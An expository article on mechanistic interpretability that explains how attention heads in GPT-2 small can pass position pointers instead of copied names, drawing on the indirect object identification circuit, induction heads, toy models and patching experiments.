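# Attention heads that pass pointers instead of copying information, and what this means for circuit analysis

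## How attention heads move information between tokens

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that move information from one place in a text to another. The other components process each word or word fragment separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks, therefore spend much of their effort on what passes from one head to the next. Often that is content, such as a name, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) also describes heads that pass on only the location of the content.

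### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a numbered position. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be the model's next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

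The vector at a position persists through the whole stack. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to one another only through it.

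*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that because components only add to the stream, the final logits are a sum with one term per component, leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector. An experimenter can therefore measure how much one head contributed directly to the logit of a given word.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write into separate subspaces without interfering with each other. One vector can hold its token's identity and position, along with several facts about earlier tokens. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component removes it.

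### Inside a single head

Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i. A head at position i multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector x_j at each position j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score for position j is the dot product of the query and that key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension d_h:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

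A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

In the language models at issue here, j and m run only over positions up to and including i, because a mask blocks attention to later tokens. Finally the head adds its output to the residual stream at position i:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The matrix W_OV is the product of two smaller matrices, one that reads from the attended position and one that writes to the current position.

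The last formula separates an attention head into two parts. The QK circuit computes the weights A_ij from queries and keys alone, which determines the positions the head reads from. The OV circuit applies the matrix W_OV to the vectors at those positions to produce the content the head moves, and has no influence on which positions are chosen. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from how the model computes its attention patterns.

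Suppose a head at the third position of a three-token text has scores of 10, 0 and 0 for the three positions. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the first position gets a weight of 22,026/22,028, or about 0.9999, and the other two get about 0.00005 each. The head's output is therefore very close to W_OV x_1. If an earlier component changes the query at position 3 so that the scores become 0, 10 and 0, the output becomes almost exactly W_OV x_2, even though nothing at positions 1 and 2 has changed.

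The weights don't change in proportion to the scores. If the top score drops from 10 to 5, the weight on the first position falls by little more than one percentage point, to 0.987. At a score of 2, the weight is 0.787. When a head already attends strongly to one position, its query or key can therefore change a lot with hardly any change in its output.

OV circuits very often copy the content they receive, meaning that attending to a token raises the probability of that same token coming next. Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as significantly copying, based on a summary statistic of the OV matrix that they regard as strong evidence but not proof.

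### How one head affects another

A head in a later layer reads the residual stream through three matrices, which produce its queries, keys and values (the vectors that the OV circuit carries). An earlier head's output can affect any of these vectors, and Elhage and colleagues call the three cases query, key and value composition.

The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) uses the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where "Nathan" is split into the tokens "N" and "athan". GPT-2 confidently continues with "athan". In the simplest account, a previous-token head in an early layer adds a vector at the position of "athan" that means roughly "the token before this one is N". This vector contributes to the key at "athan", which then matches the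 query of a later induction head at the final "N". The induction head therefore attends to "athan", and its OV circuit copies that token to the output. Without the early head, the key at "athan" would contain no information about the preceding token, so the query could not match it.

The other two kinds appear together in the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. At the second "John", heads they named Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal about the repetition. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and move that signal to the final position. This is value composition because the first group changes what the second group carries.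 The signal reaches the end of the sentence in two hops.

A third group, the Name Mover Heads, also works at the final "to" and copies whichever name it attends to. Through query composition, the output of the S-Inhibition Heads enters the Name Mover Heads' queries and lowers their attention to the first "John", so they copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' contribution to those queries with their contribution on a sentence with unrelated names, and attention to the first "John" went up.

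When two heads compose through values, they behave like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this combined head a virtual attention head. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single movement of information in this way, because the earlier head changes where the later one attends.

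### Where position information comes from

The score formula does not depend on the order of the tokens. Without added position information, a head could tell "John saw Mary" from "Mary saw John" only through the mask, which gives each position a different set of visible tokens. Transformer designers therefore supply position information separately, and how they do it affects what a head can send.

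GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the token's vector before the first layer. The residual stream therefore starts as the sum of a token part and a position part. An OV circuit can in principle move the position part to another token, just as it would move a name.

Most recent open models use rotary position embeddings instead. *CoPE* (2026) describes them as the dominant choice in modern language models, and *CommVQ* (2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen among the open models that use them. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A dot product depends on the angle between two arrows, so if the arrows for positions m and n turn by mθ and nθ, position affects the score only through the difference (m − n)θ. For example, position affects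 the score between tokens 107 and 104 in the same way as between tokens 7 and 4.

Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the standard formula, as *LeRoPE* (2026) gives it, pair m turns by b^(−2m/d_h) radians per token, with b usually set to 10,000. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model Gemma 7B builds its sharply positional attention patterns from the fastest rotations but generally relies much more on the slowest ones. They suspect that the slowest rotations carry information about meaning.

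Rotary embeddings change only queries and keys. They add nothing to the residual stream, so at the first layer an OV circuit has no position vector to read. Positional information can still enter the stream later, because a head whose attention depends on position can produce an output that also depends on it, but the model has to compute that information. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position embeddings in the residual stream therefore have a second way to build induction heads, which rotary models lack. A mechanism from GPT-2 that relies on those embeddings may not exist in the same form in a newer model.

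### The basic tools of circuit analysis

Wang and colleagues represent a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John.

Researchers commonly measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 between the right and the wrong name in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Components that favour names in general don't affect the difference, because they raise both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an intervention that only lowers the wrong answer's logit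 also increases the difference, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

Ablation means disabling a component to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of texts, which removes only what varies between those texts. The results can be misleading when other components compensate for the missing one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

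Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on a counterfactual input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the original input, "The Colosseum is in", with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two inputs, so what patching can reveal depends on how the inputs differ.

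An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the patched component may still be part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that responds only if two earlier components both supply the right signal. Patching either of the two alone does nothing, because the other still has its old value, even though both belong to the circuit. This is plausible because every attention score is a product of a query and a key. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, is therefore too quick to interpret an unchanged answer as meaning that the relevant information was elsewhere.

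In ordinary activation patching, the new activation affects everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen connections, such as those from one head to the queries of another, so that the experimenter can separate a direct influence from one that passes through a third head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths and used it on a two-layer model to test the simple account of induction heads, one of the best understood mechanisms in the field. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing and 100% matches the full model's loss on every example, the account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when the relevant tokens could also reach the induction heads through the other first-layer heads.

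## What it means to send a pointer instead of a copy

Wang and colleagues write that some heads in GPT-2 small communicate by "sharing the location of a piece of information instead of copying it". The phrase comes from a short list of findings near the end of their paper, and it leaves open what counts as sharing a location. A usable definition should let an experimenter take a signal that one head writes and decide whether it is a pointer. Four conditions do this:

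1. The signal changes when the item moves to another place.
2. The signal stays the same when a different item takes the same place.
3. The signal affects the model's output by changing where a later head attends.
4. The later head brings back whatever lies at that place when it reads, even if the content has changed since the earlier head ran.

Condition 1 rules out signals that are the same wherever the item appears, such as one that only indicates that some name occurs twice. Condition 2 rules out copies, because a copy of "Mary" changes when the name changes. Condition 3 rules out a position that the model only reports, as when it answers "the fourth" when asked which word is the verb. Condition 4 rules out a head that attends to the right place but moves no information that depends on the content there.

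The "place" can be a token's position in the text, its distance from the current token, or its rank in the order of mention. The conditions apply to individual signals rather than whole heads because one head can write several signals at once.

### A toy case

Suppose a text has three cells holding the letters K, R and T, followed by a fourth position where the model has to output the letter from the marked cell. Cell 2 is marked, so the right answer is R. As in GPT-2, the residual stream vector at each cell is the sum of a letter vector and a position vector. For cell 2, these are e(R) and p_2. All the letter and position vectors have length one, and the dot product of any two different ones is zero.

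At the fourth position, head A attends to the marked cell. In the copying model, head A's OV circuit passes on the letter part, so the head writes e(R) at the fourth position, and the output layer turns that vector into R.

In the pointing model, head A's OV circuit passes on the position part instead, so head A writes p_2, which isn't an answer yet. Head B, in a later layer, multiplies p_2 by 10 to form its query and uses the position parts of the three cells as keys. Leaving aside the division by √d_h, the scores are

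10 p_2 · p_1 = 0,  10 p_2 · p_2 = 10,  10 p_2 · p_3 = 0

and softmax gives cell 2 a weight of about 0.9999. Head B's OV circuit passes on the letter part, so this model outputs R as well.

The code p_2 now occurs in two places. In cell 2 it is the address, the code that a query has to match, and the letter beside it is the payload. At the fourth position, p_2 is the pointer. Head B dereferences the pointer, meaning that it uses attention to follow the pointer and fetch the payload. Elhage and colleagues also compare position embeddings to token addresses, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies the terms address, pointer and payload to language models that answer questions about stories.

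Both models always output the letter in the marked cell, so changing the input text can't distinguish them. An experimenter can tell them apart by overwriting the residual stream at the cells after head A runs and before head B does.

| Change | Copying model | Pointing model |
|---|---|---|
| The letter in cell 2 becomes M before head A runs | M | M |
| The letter in cell 2 becomes M after head A has run | R | M |
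| The letters in cells 2 and 3 trade places after head A has run | R | T |
| The whole vectors in cells 2 and 3, position codes included, trade places after head A has run | R | R |

When the letter changes late, the copying model still outputs the old letter because e(R) has already reached the fourth position. The pointing model outputs the new letter because head B reads cell 2 only after the change.

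In the last row, swapping whole vectors moves the address along with the payload, so head B's query now matches cell 3, and the head finds R there again. The two models then give the same result, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the pointing model had copied the letter. A pointer leads to a matching address, and in a real model that address may or may not stay with a fixed token.

The pointing model needs an extra head and an extra layer to reach the same answer. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a post proposing small research projects, suggests that training might still produce such a mechanism because a model has to distinguish thousands of possible names, so passing on a position seems far more efficient. Picking one of two names in a sentence takes one yes-or-no distinction, while picking one of a thousand possible names takes about ten. The saving applies only to the heads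 that pass the pointer along, since the head that finally fetches the name must be able to carry any of them. The argument is a conjecture, and the post leaves open whether models use pointers widely.

### What a signal carries and how the model uses it

Descriptions of attention circuits often merge two questions, whether a signal carries content or a location, and whether the model reads the signal into its output or uses it to steer a later head's attention. The answers are independent, so there are four combinations. The table is a working classification, not a standard one in the field.

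| | The model reads the signal into its output | The signal steers a later head's attention |
|---|---|---|
| **The signal carries content** | An ordinary copy. A Name Mover Head writes "Mary" and the model outputs "Mary". | A copy that serves as a search term. A previous-token head writes "N" at the next token, where it becomes part of a key. |
| **The signal carries a location** | A reported position. The model answers "cell 2". | A pointer. Head A writes p_2 and head B fetches the letter. |

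The kind of composition between two heads shows how the later head uses the early head's output, but not what that output contains. If path patching shows that an early head affects a later head through its queries, then the early head's output influences where the later head attends. It could do so with a name or with a position. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small send the Name Mover Heads both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, through the same queries.

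A signal can also pass through several heads before it affects attention. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes "relay heads" that fetch a pointer from one token and write it at another without following it. These heads copy in the sense that their OV circuits reproduce the pointer. Since OV circuits move both pointers and copied information, the distinction between the two depends on what the vector encodes.

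### Two ways to build an induction head

Induction heads show why the distinction is easy to miss, because a model can continue [A][B] … [A] with [B] using either a copy or a pointer. Suppose A is at positions 5 and 20, and B is at position 6.

In the previous-token construction from the Nathan example, an early head copies A into the residual stream at position 6, where the induction head's query from position 20 matches it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that B is irrelevant to this match. B matters only afterwards, when the OV circuit copies it to the output.

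Olsson and colleagues also describe a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, for which they have seen evidence in GPT-2. Here the early head, working at position 20, attends back to the earlier A at position 5 and copies that token's position embedding, so position 20 holds a code for position 5. The induction head's query circuit shifts this code forward by one step, to position 6, and the resulting query matches the position embedding there. The head then copies B as before.

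The forward step is simple if position codes lie on a circle. Let the code for position t be p(t) = (cos ωt, sin ωt), where ω is a fixed angle. A rotation by ω turns it into

p(t + 1) = (cos(ωt + ω), sin(ωt + ω))

and because the rotation is the same for every t, one fixed matrix can perform it anywhere in the text. The match between the rotated code and the code at position j is then

p(t + 1) · p(j) = cos(ω(t + 1 − j))

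which is 1 exactly at j = t + 1. A single circle isn't enough, though. With ω at one radian, a neighbouring position scores 0.54, but a position six tokens away scores 0.96 and almost ties with the right one. With ω at a hundredth of a radian, the immediate neighbours score 0.99995, so the head can't separate them from the target. Codes that combine several speeds avoid both problems.

GPT-2 learned its position embeddings during training, so they aren't guaranteed to have such a shape, but they come fairly close. According to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, the vectors lie on a helix, a curve that circles while it advances. Each step along a helix is the same rotation plus the same small shift along the axis, so a fixed matrix and a constant can produce it. The post doesn't explain why GPT-2 learned this shape.

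Both constructions attend from position 20 to position 6 and predict B, but the early head writes something different in each. Simple changes to the text reveal the difference.

| Text | Early head's signal, previous-token construction | Early head's signal, pointer arithmetic | Prediction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | p(5) | B |
| C replaces A at both places | C | p(5) | B |
| Ten extra tokens precede the text | A | p(15) | B |
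| D replaces B | A | p(5) | D |

The previous-token construction meets conditions 3 and 4, because its signal changes where the induction head attends, and the induction head then retrieves whatever token follows the earlier A. It fails conditions 1 and 2, because the signal depends on A's identity, not its position. Pointer arithmetic meets all four. So if an experiment changes only B and the prediction changes to match, it shows that the later head retrieves information, but not that it used a pointer to find it.

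The usual test for induction heads can't show which construction a head uses either. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that next token's logit. Heads of either construction would do this. The post *some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, distinguishes this behavioural definition from the mechanistic one that Elhage and colleagues gave for small models. According to the post, many people wrongly believe that researchers have worked out the mechanism in larger language models, when they have mostly measured the behaviour.

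There is much less evidence for pointer arithmetic than for the previous-token construction. Olsson and colleagues mention the GPT-2 case in a few sentences and give no measurements for it. The models in their own study keep position information out of the residual stream, so the mechanism isn't available to them. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both constructions, says that pointer arithmetic seems to form less easily. It adds that a model without position embeddings in its residual stream could in theory build the mechanism from positions it infers itself, though the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that any model does.

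The circuit of Wang and colleagues shows that a head can use copied information to find where to attend and still send a pointer. How a head finds where to attend is therefore not enough to infer what it sends. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the queries of GPT-2 small's Induction Heads at the second "John", as pointer arithmetic would require, and found no significant effect. They did find two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2, that affect the Induction Heads through their keys. On this task, then, the Induction Heads appear to rely on copied content to find where to attend. But Wang and colleagues conclude that later heads use the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". They did not investigate how the Induction Heads produce this output.

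The mechanism in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* differs from both constructions. The model copies the same reference to two places, beside the content it will need and to the later token where it will use that content, and attention then matches the two copies. By contrast, a previous-token head writes its information only at the following token.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

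A copy is hardest to classify when it only steers attention. When the S-Inhibition Heads send the name "John" to the end of the sentence, the name steers the Name Mover Heads away from any position where "John" occurs, rather than supplying the output. One could reasonably call this a pointer because it picks out positions, much as a programmer can use a record's name to find its location.

By the four conditions, a search term is a copy, even though its effect resembles a pointer's. The two respond differently to the same intervention. In a third version of the toy model, head A writes e(R) and head B searches the cells for that letter. If the letter in cell 2 changes to M after head A has run, no cell matches. All three scores are then zero, so each cell gets a weight of one third and head B returns an equal blend of K, M and T. After the same change, the copying model returns R and the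 pointing model returns M. A search term also matches every cell that holds the same content. If R were in two cells, head B would attend to both equally, whereas p_2 would still pick out only cell 2.

A pointer can also direct attention away from a position. The position signal in GPT-2 small makes the Name Mover Heads avoid the position of the first "John", whatever name is there. This signal meets the first three conditions, but the later head does not retrieve the content of the encoded position. In the toy model, this corresponds to a query of −10 p_2, which gives scores of 0, −10 and 0, so head B returns an almost even mixture of K and T. If cells 1 and 2 are the only candidates, the weight on cell 1 is above 0.9999, and head B returns whatever letter cell 1 holds at that moment.

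With two candidates, an instruction to avoid one is equivalent to an instruction to attend to the other, so condition 4 holds for the place that remains. Wang and colleagues sensibly count such a signal as a pointer. But with three or more candidates, excluding one place doesn't determine the answer, and something else has to choose among the rest.

To send a pointer, a head's OV circuit has to write a code for the location as part of its output. Every head fetches what lies at the positions with large attention weights, but this doesn't make every head send a pointer, because the weights exist only inside the head and never enter the residual stream. A later head can read only the sum that results from them. In the copying model, head A attends to cell 2 and writes e(R), and head B can't determine from e(R) that the letter came from cell 2.

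This also limits what an attention map can show. The map shows which positions a head reads, but not what information it moves. Head A attends to cell 2 with the same weight in both toy models, so its map is the same whether it sends a copy or a pointer. Head B's map in the pointing model is more informative, because it shows the step where the model follows the pointer. But a head that searches for the letter R would produce the same map on the original text.

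### Pointer networks

An earlier use of "pointer" in machine learning is easy to confuse with this one. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced an architecture whose outputs are positions in its input. It was meant for problems such as sorting a list of any length, where the number of possible answers at each step depends on the input's length. A network with a fixed output vocabulary can't easily handle these problems. A pointer network can sort the numbers 30, 10 and 20 by outputting the positions 2, 3 and 1.

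Earlier models with attention used the weights to blend information from the input into a single vector for further processing. Vinyals and colleagues instead used the weights as the answer, so the network's output is the position with the largest weight. In the table of signals and uses, this is a location that the model outputs directly, without a later head having to follow it.

Pointer networks are also trained differently from language models. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) notes that pointer networks and ordinary attention have almost the same implementation but differ in principle. In a pointer network, each pointing step has a label, so anyone can check whether the network pointed to the right element. If GPT-2 learns to pass positions between its heads, no label specifies which position a given head should send, because its training data contain only text.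 Researchers have to infer the encoding by intervening on the model.

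## The position signal in GPT-2 small

The idea that attention heads pass pointers comes from a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John, who is named twice, is the giver, and Mary is the receiver.

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses 15 sentence templates, filled with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every name is a single token, so two sentences from the same template line up position by position, and an experimenter can move activations between them. Each template has an ABBA version, which names the receiver first ("Mary and John", then "John"), and a BABA version, which names the giver first ("John and Mary", then "John"). GPT-2 small gives the receiver's name a higher probability than the giver's in 99.3% of the sentences,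 and the receiver's name has an average probability of 49%.

The circuit they propose contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | moves information about the name one token forward |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 3.0 and the less clear-cut 0.10 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals the repetition |
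| Induction Heads | 5.5, 6.9 and the less clear-cut 5.8, 5.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | signals the repetition |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" | moves the signal into the Name Mover Heads' queries |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | varies | takes over if the Name Mover Heads are missing |
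| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |

### Tracing the signal back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, using path patching at each step to look for earlier heads that directly affect the heads they had already found. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice and no single completion is right.

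Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Mover Heads, had the largest positive effect on the logit difference. At the final "to", they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To test what they do with a name, the researchers multiplied the residual stream vectors at name tokens by each head's OV matrix and converted the results to logits. The same name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Name Mover Heads therefore copy whichever name they attend to, so the answer depends on what determines where they attend.

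Path patching into the Name Mover Heads' queries identified the four S-Inhibition Heads. These heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They don't attend directly to the first "John". If their output contains information about where the first "John" is, that information must already have been in the residual stream at the second "John".

Four earlier heads are the likely source, because they had the largest effect on the S-Inhibition Heads' values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John" ("went" in the example). The heads behave the same way outside the task, on random token sequences that occur twice in a row. There, 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three heads that attend most to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five that attend most to the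 token after that occurrence.

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear attention patterns. They act through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, so they influence how strongly the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that these three heads amplify the signal that the other heads write at that position.

The circuit performs poorly without this route. With the output of every attention head outside the circuit fixed at its average, the circuit's 26 heads produced a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's. The difference fell to 0.60 without the three Duplicate Token Heads, to 0.97 without the four Induction Heads, and to 0.24 without the S-Inhibition Heads, which left the logits of the two names almost equal.

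### Separating the place from the name

The S-Inhibition Heads could lower attention to the first "John" in two ways. Their output could contain the name, so that the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, or it could contain the position, so that they attend less to that position whatever name is there. An ordinary sentence can't distinguish the two, because "John" is the name at that position.

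Wang and colleagues therefore took the outputs of all four heads from a second sentence and inserted them into the run on the original one. All later heads then recomputed their own outputs. The second sentence could differ from the original in three ways:

- Random names replace the original names, with the same random name at both places where a name repeats.
- The first two names trade places.
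- The receiver becomes the giver, so that the other name repeats.

Combining these changes gives six datasets, including the unchanged one. In the table, the original sentence is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A positive logit difference means the model prefers "Mary", and a negative one means it prefers "John". The names are only examples, since the measured values are averages over many sentences.

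| Names in the sentence that supplies the signal | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul, then Paul | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary, then Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary, then John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
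| Paul and Anna, then Paul | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John, then Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The best evidence for a pointer comes from the sentences about Anna and Paul. Neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs in them, so the S-Inhibition Heads' output from those sentences can't contain either name. When Anna comes first and Paul repeats, the model still prefers "Mary" by 2.45. When Paul comes first and repeats, the model switches to "John" and prefers it by 1.96, which makes "John" about seven times as probable as "Mary". These two source sentences differ only in the order of the names. The model must get "Mary" and "John" from the original sentence, where the Name Mover Heads read them after the signal from the other sentence has arrived.

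This also confirms the fourth condition for a pointer, that the later head retrieves whatever is at the place when it reads. The toy model test checked this by changing the letter in a cell after the first head had run. Taking the signal from another sentence tests the same condition here, because the content at that place is different.

The fitted values come from a formula that adds the two signals:

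logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. For example, an original position signal with an inverted name gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32.

The effects of the position and name signals on the logit difference approximately add up. Inverting the position signal changes the logit difference by a similar amount whatever the name signal is: 4.54 with the original name, 4.41 with a random name and 4.93 with the inverted name. Inverting the name signal changes it by 1.78 with the original position signal and by 2.17 with the inverted one. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal.

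Wang and colleagues report that the fit's average error is 7% of the baseline. The fitted value is too low in all six cases, by between 0.14 and 0.45, because the formula has no constant term. Adding a constant of 0.28 without changing the two coefficients reduces the average error from 0.28 to 0.10. A positive constant would mean that something other than these four heads also slightly favours the right name, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

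The two coefficients are only partly comparable, because a random name makes the token signal irrelevant but nothing does the same for the position signal. The repeated name always comes either first or second, so the experiment measures what happens when the position signal is wrong, not when it is absent.

It also defines "position" very loosely. All six datasets vary only the order of two names, so any code that differs between the two orders would give the same measured values. The code could be, for example, a token's position in the text, its distance from the second "John", or its rank among the names.

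The effect on attention is consistent with the effect on the logits. Inverting both signals made the Name Mover Heads attend to the first "John" instead of "Mary" and copy that name. According to Wang and colleagues, the two signals together account for the full average difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John".

### Where the two signals originate

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment one step earlier, on the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When the outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, the drop was less than 8% as large.

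So the position signal arises at or before the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and the S-Inhibition Heads relay it to the end of the sentence. The token signal must take another route. The residual stream at the second "John" contains that token's identity from the start, and the S-Inhibition Heads attend to that position anyway, so they can probably copy the name without help from the earlier heads.

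This also explains how a single S-Inhibition Head can send both kinds of signal. It reads one residual stream vector that encodes both a name and a position, and its OV circuit can move both at once.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the OV matrices of the Duplicate Token Heads, which would have shown whether these heads copy position embeddings. They also did not test whether the heads' QK matrices detect repeated tokens in general, and they did not analyse the weights of the Induction Heads. The evidence that the Induction Heads write the position comes from their attention patterns and from patching.

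The study also leaves open what GPT-2's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do. Each layer has one, which processes each position separately. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer changed the logit difference to −1.1, even though removing any one of them had little effect. They could therefore help compute or transform the code that the heads pass along.

### A pointer to the wrong answer

The position signal marks the position of "John" as one to avoid, so the Name Mover Heads that receive it retrieve "Mary" instead.

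This works because the Name Mover Heads attend to names even without the signal, and lowering attention to one of the two candidates is enough to favor the other.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on sentences in which the receiver's name also occurs twice, so repetition no longer shows which name to avoid.

The description "a place to avoid" is also only partly right, because the same heads appear to work differently in the two versions of the templates. They differ because of what the position signal encodes.

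### Is the code a distance?

Wang and colleagues did not fully determine what the position signal is, and called this question one of the most interesting directions for further work. They expected the signal to be mostly a relative position, meaning the distance between the two occurrences of "John". In the example, the first "John" is token 4 and the second is token 10, so the signal would mean "six tokens back".

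Their evidence came from patching in the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from sentences with extra text at the beginning. The extra text moved all the names but kept the distance between the two occurrences of "John" the same. The average logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after it.

This is good evidence that the signal doesn't encode absolute position in the text. It is weak evidence that the signal encodes a distance, because adding text at the beginning also preserves the order of the names and every other relation between the words in the sentence. The researchers themselves have described their evidence for a relative pointer as quite small.

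A distance would also need to be converted when a head moves it to another position. "Six tokens back" leads to the first "John" only from the position of the second "John". The S-Inhibition Heads move the signal to the final "to", which is token 14, and six tokens back from there is "store". The model would have to add the distance between the second "John" and the final "to" before the Name Mover Heads could use the signal. A code such as "the second name" means the same thing at every position, so a head can move it without converting it.

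### Counting words instead of tokens

Neel Nanda pursued this possibility in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*. He credits Alexandre Variengien, who worked on the original study, with observing that the signal can be patched between templates in which the names have different absolute positions. This suggests that the heads use the same code in both templates.

Nanda proposes that models learn what he calls emergent positional embeddings. A model may represent a token as part of the fourth word in the sentence, or as the second name, instead of as token number 5 in the text. This would be useful because tokenizers split words into different numbers of tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the name " Alexander" is one token, but " Neel" is two.

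Nanda tested a simple version of the idea on GPT-2 small, though not on the names task. Each text began with the same prefix of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random English words of one to three tokens each. He took the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. The probe predicted whether the word was the first, second or a later one of the seven. He trained it on 10,000 examples and tested it on words from a part of the dictionary not used in training.

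The probe relied on more than absolute position, because its answers leaned towards the correct word, whereas position alone would have given the same mix of answers for every token at a given position. For example, it usually distinguished tokens in the second word from tokens in the third, even at the same position. It was much less accurate on later words, and Nanda suspects that models are bad at counting far from an anchor such as a full stop or a line break.

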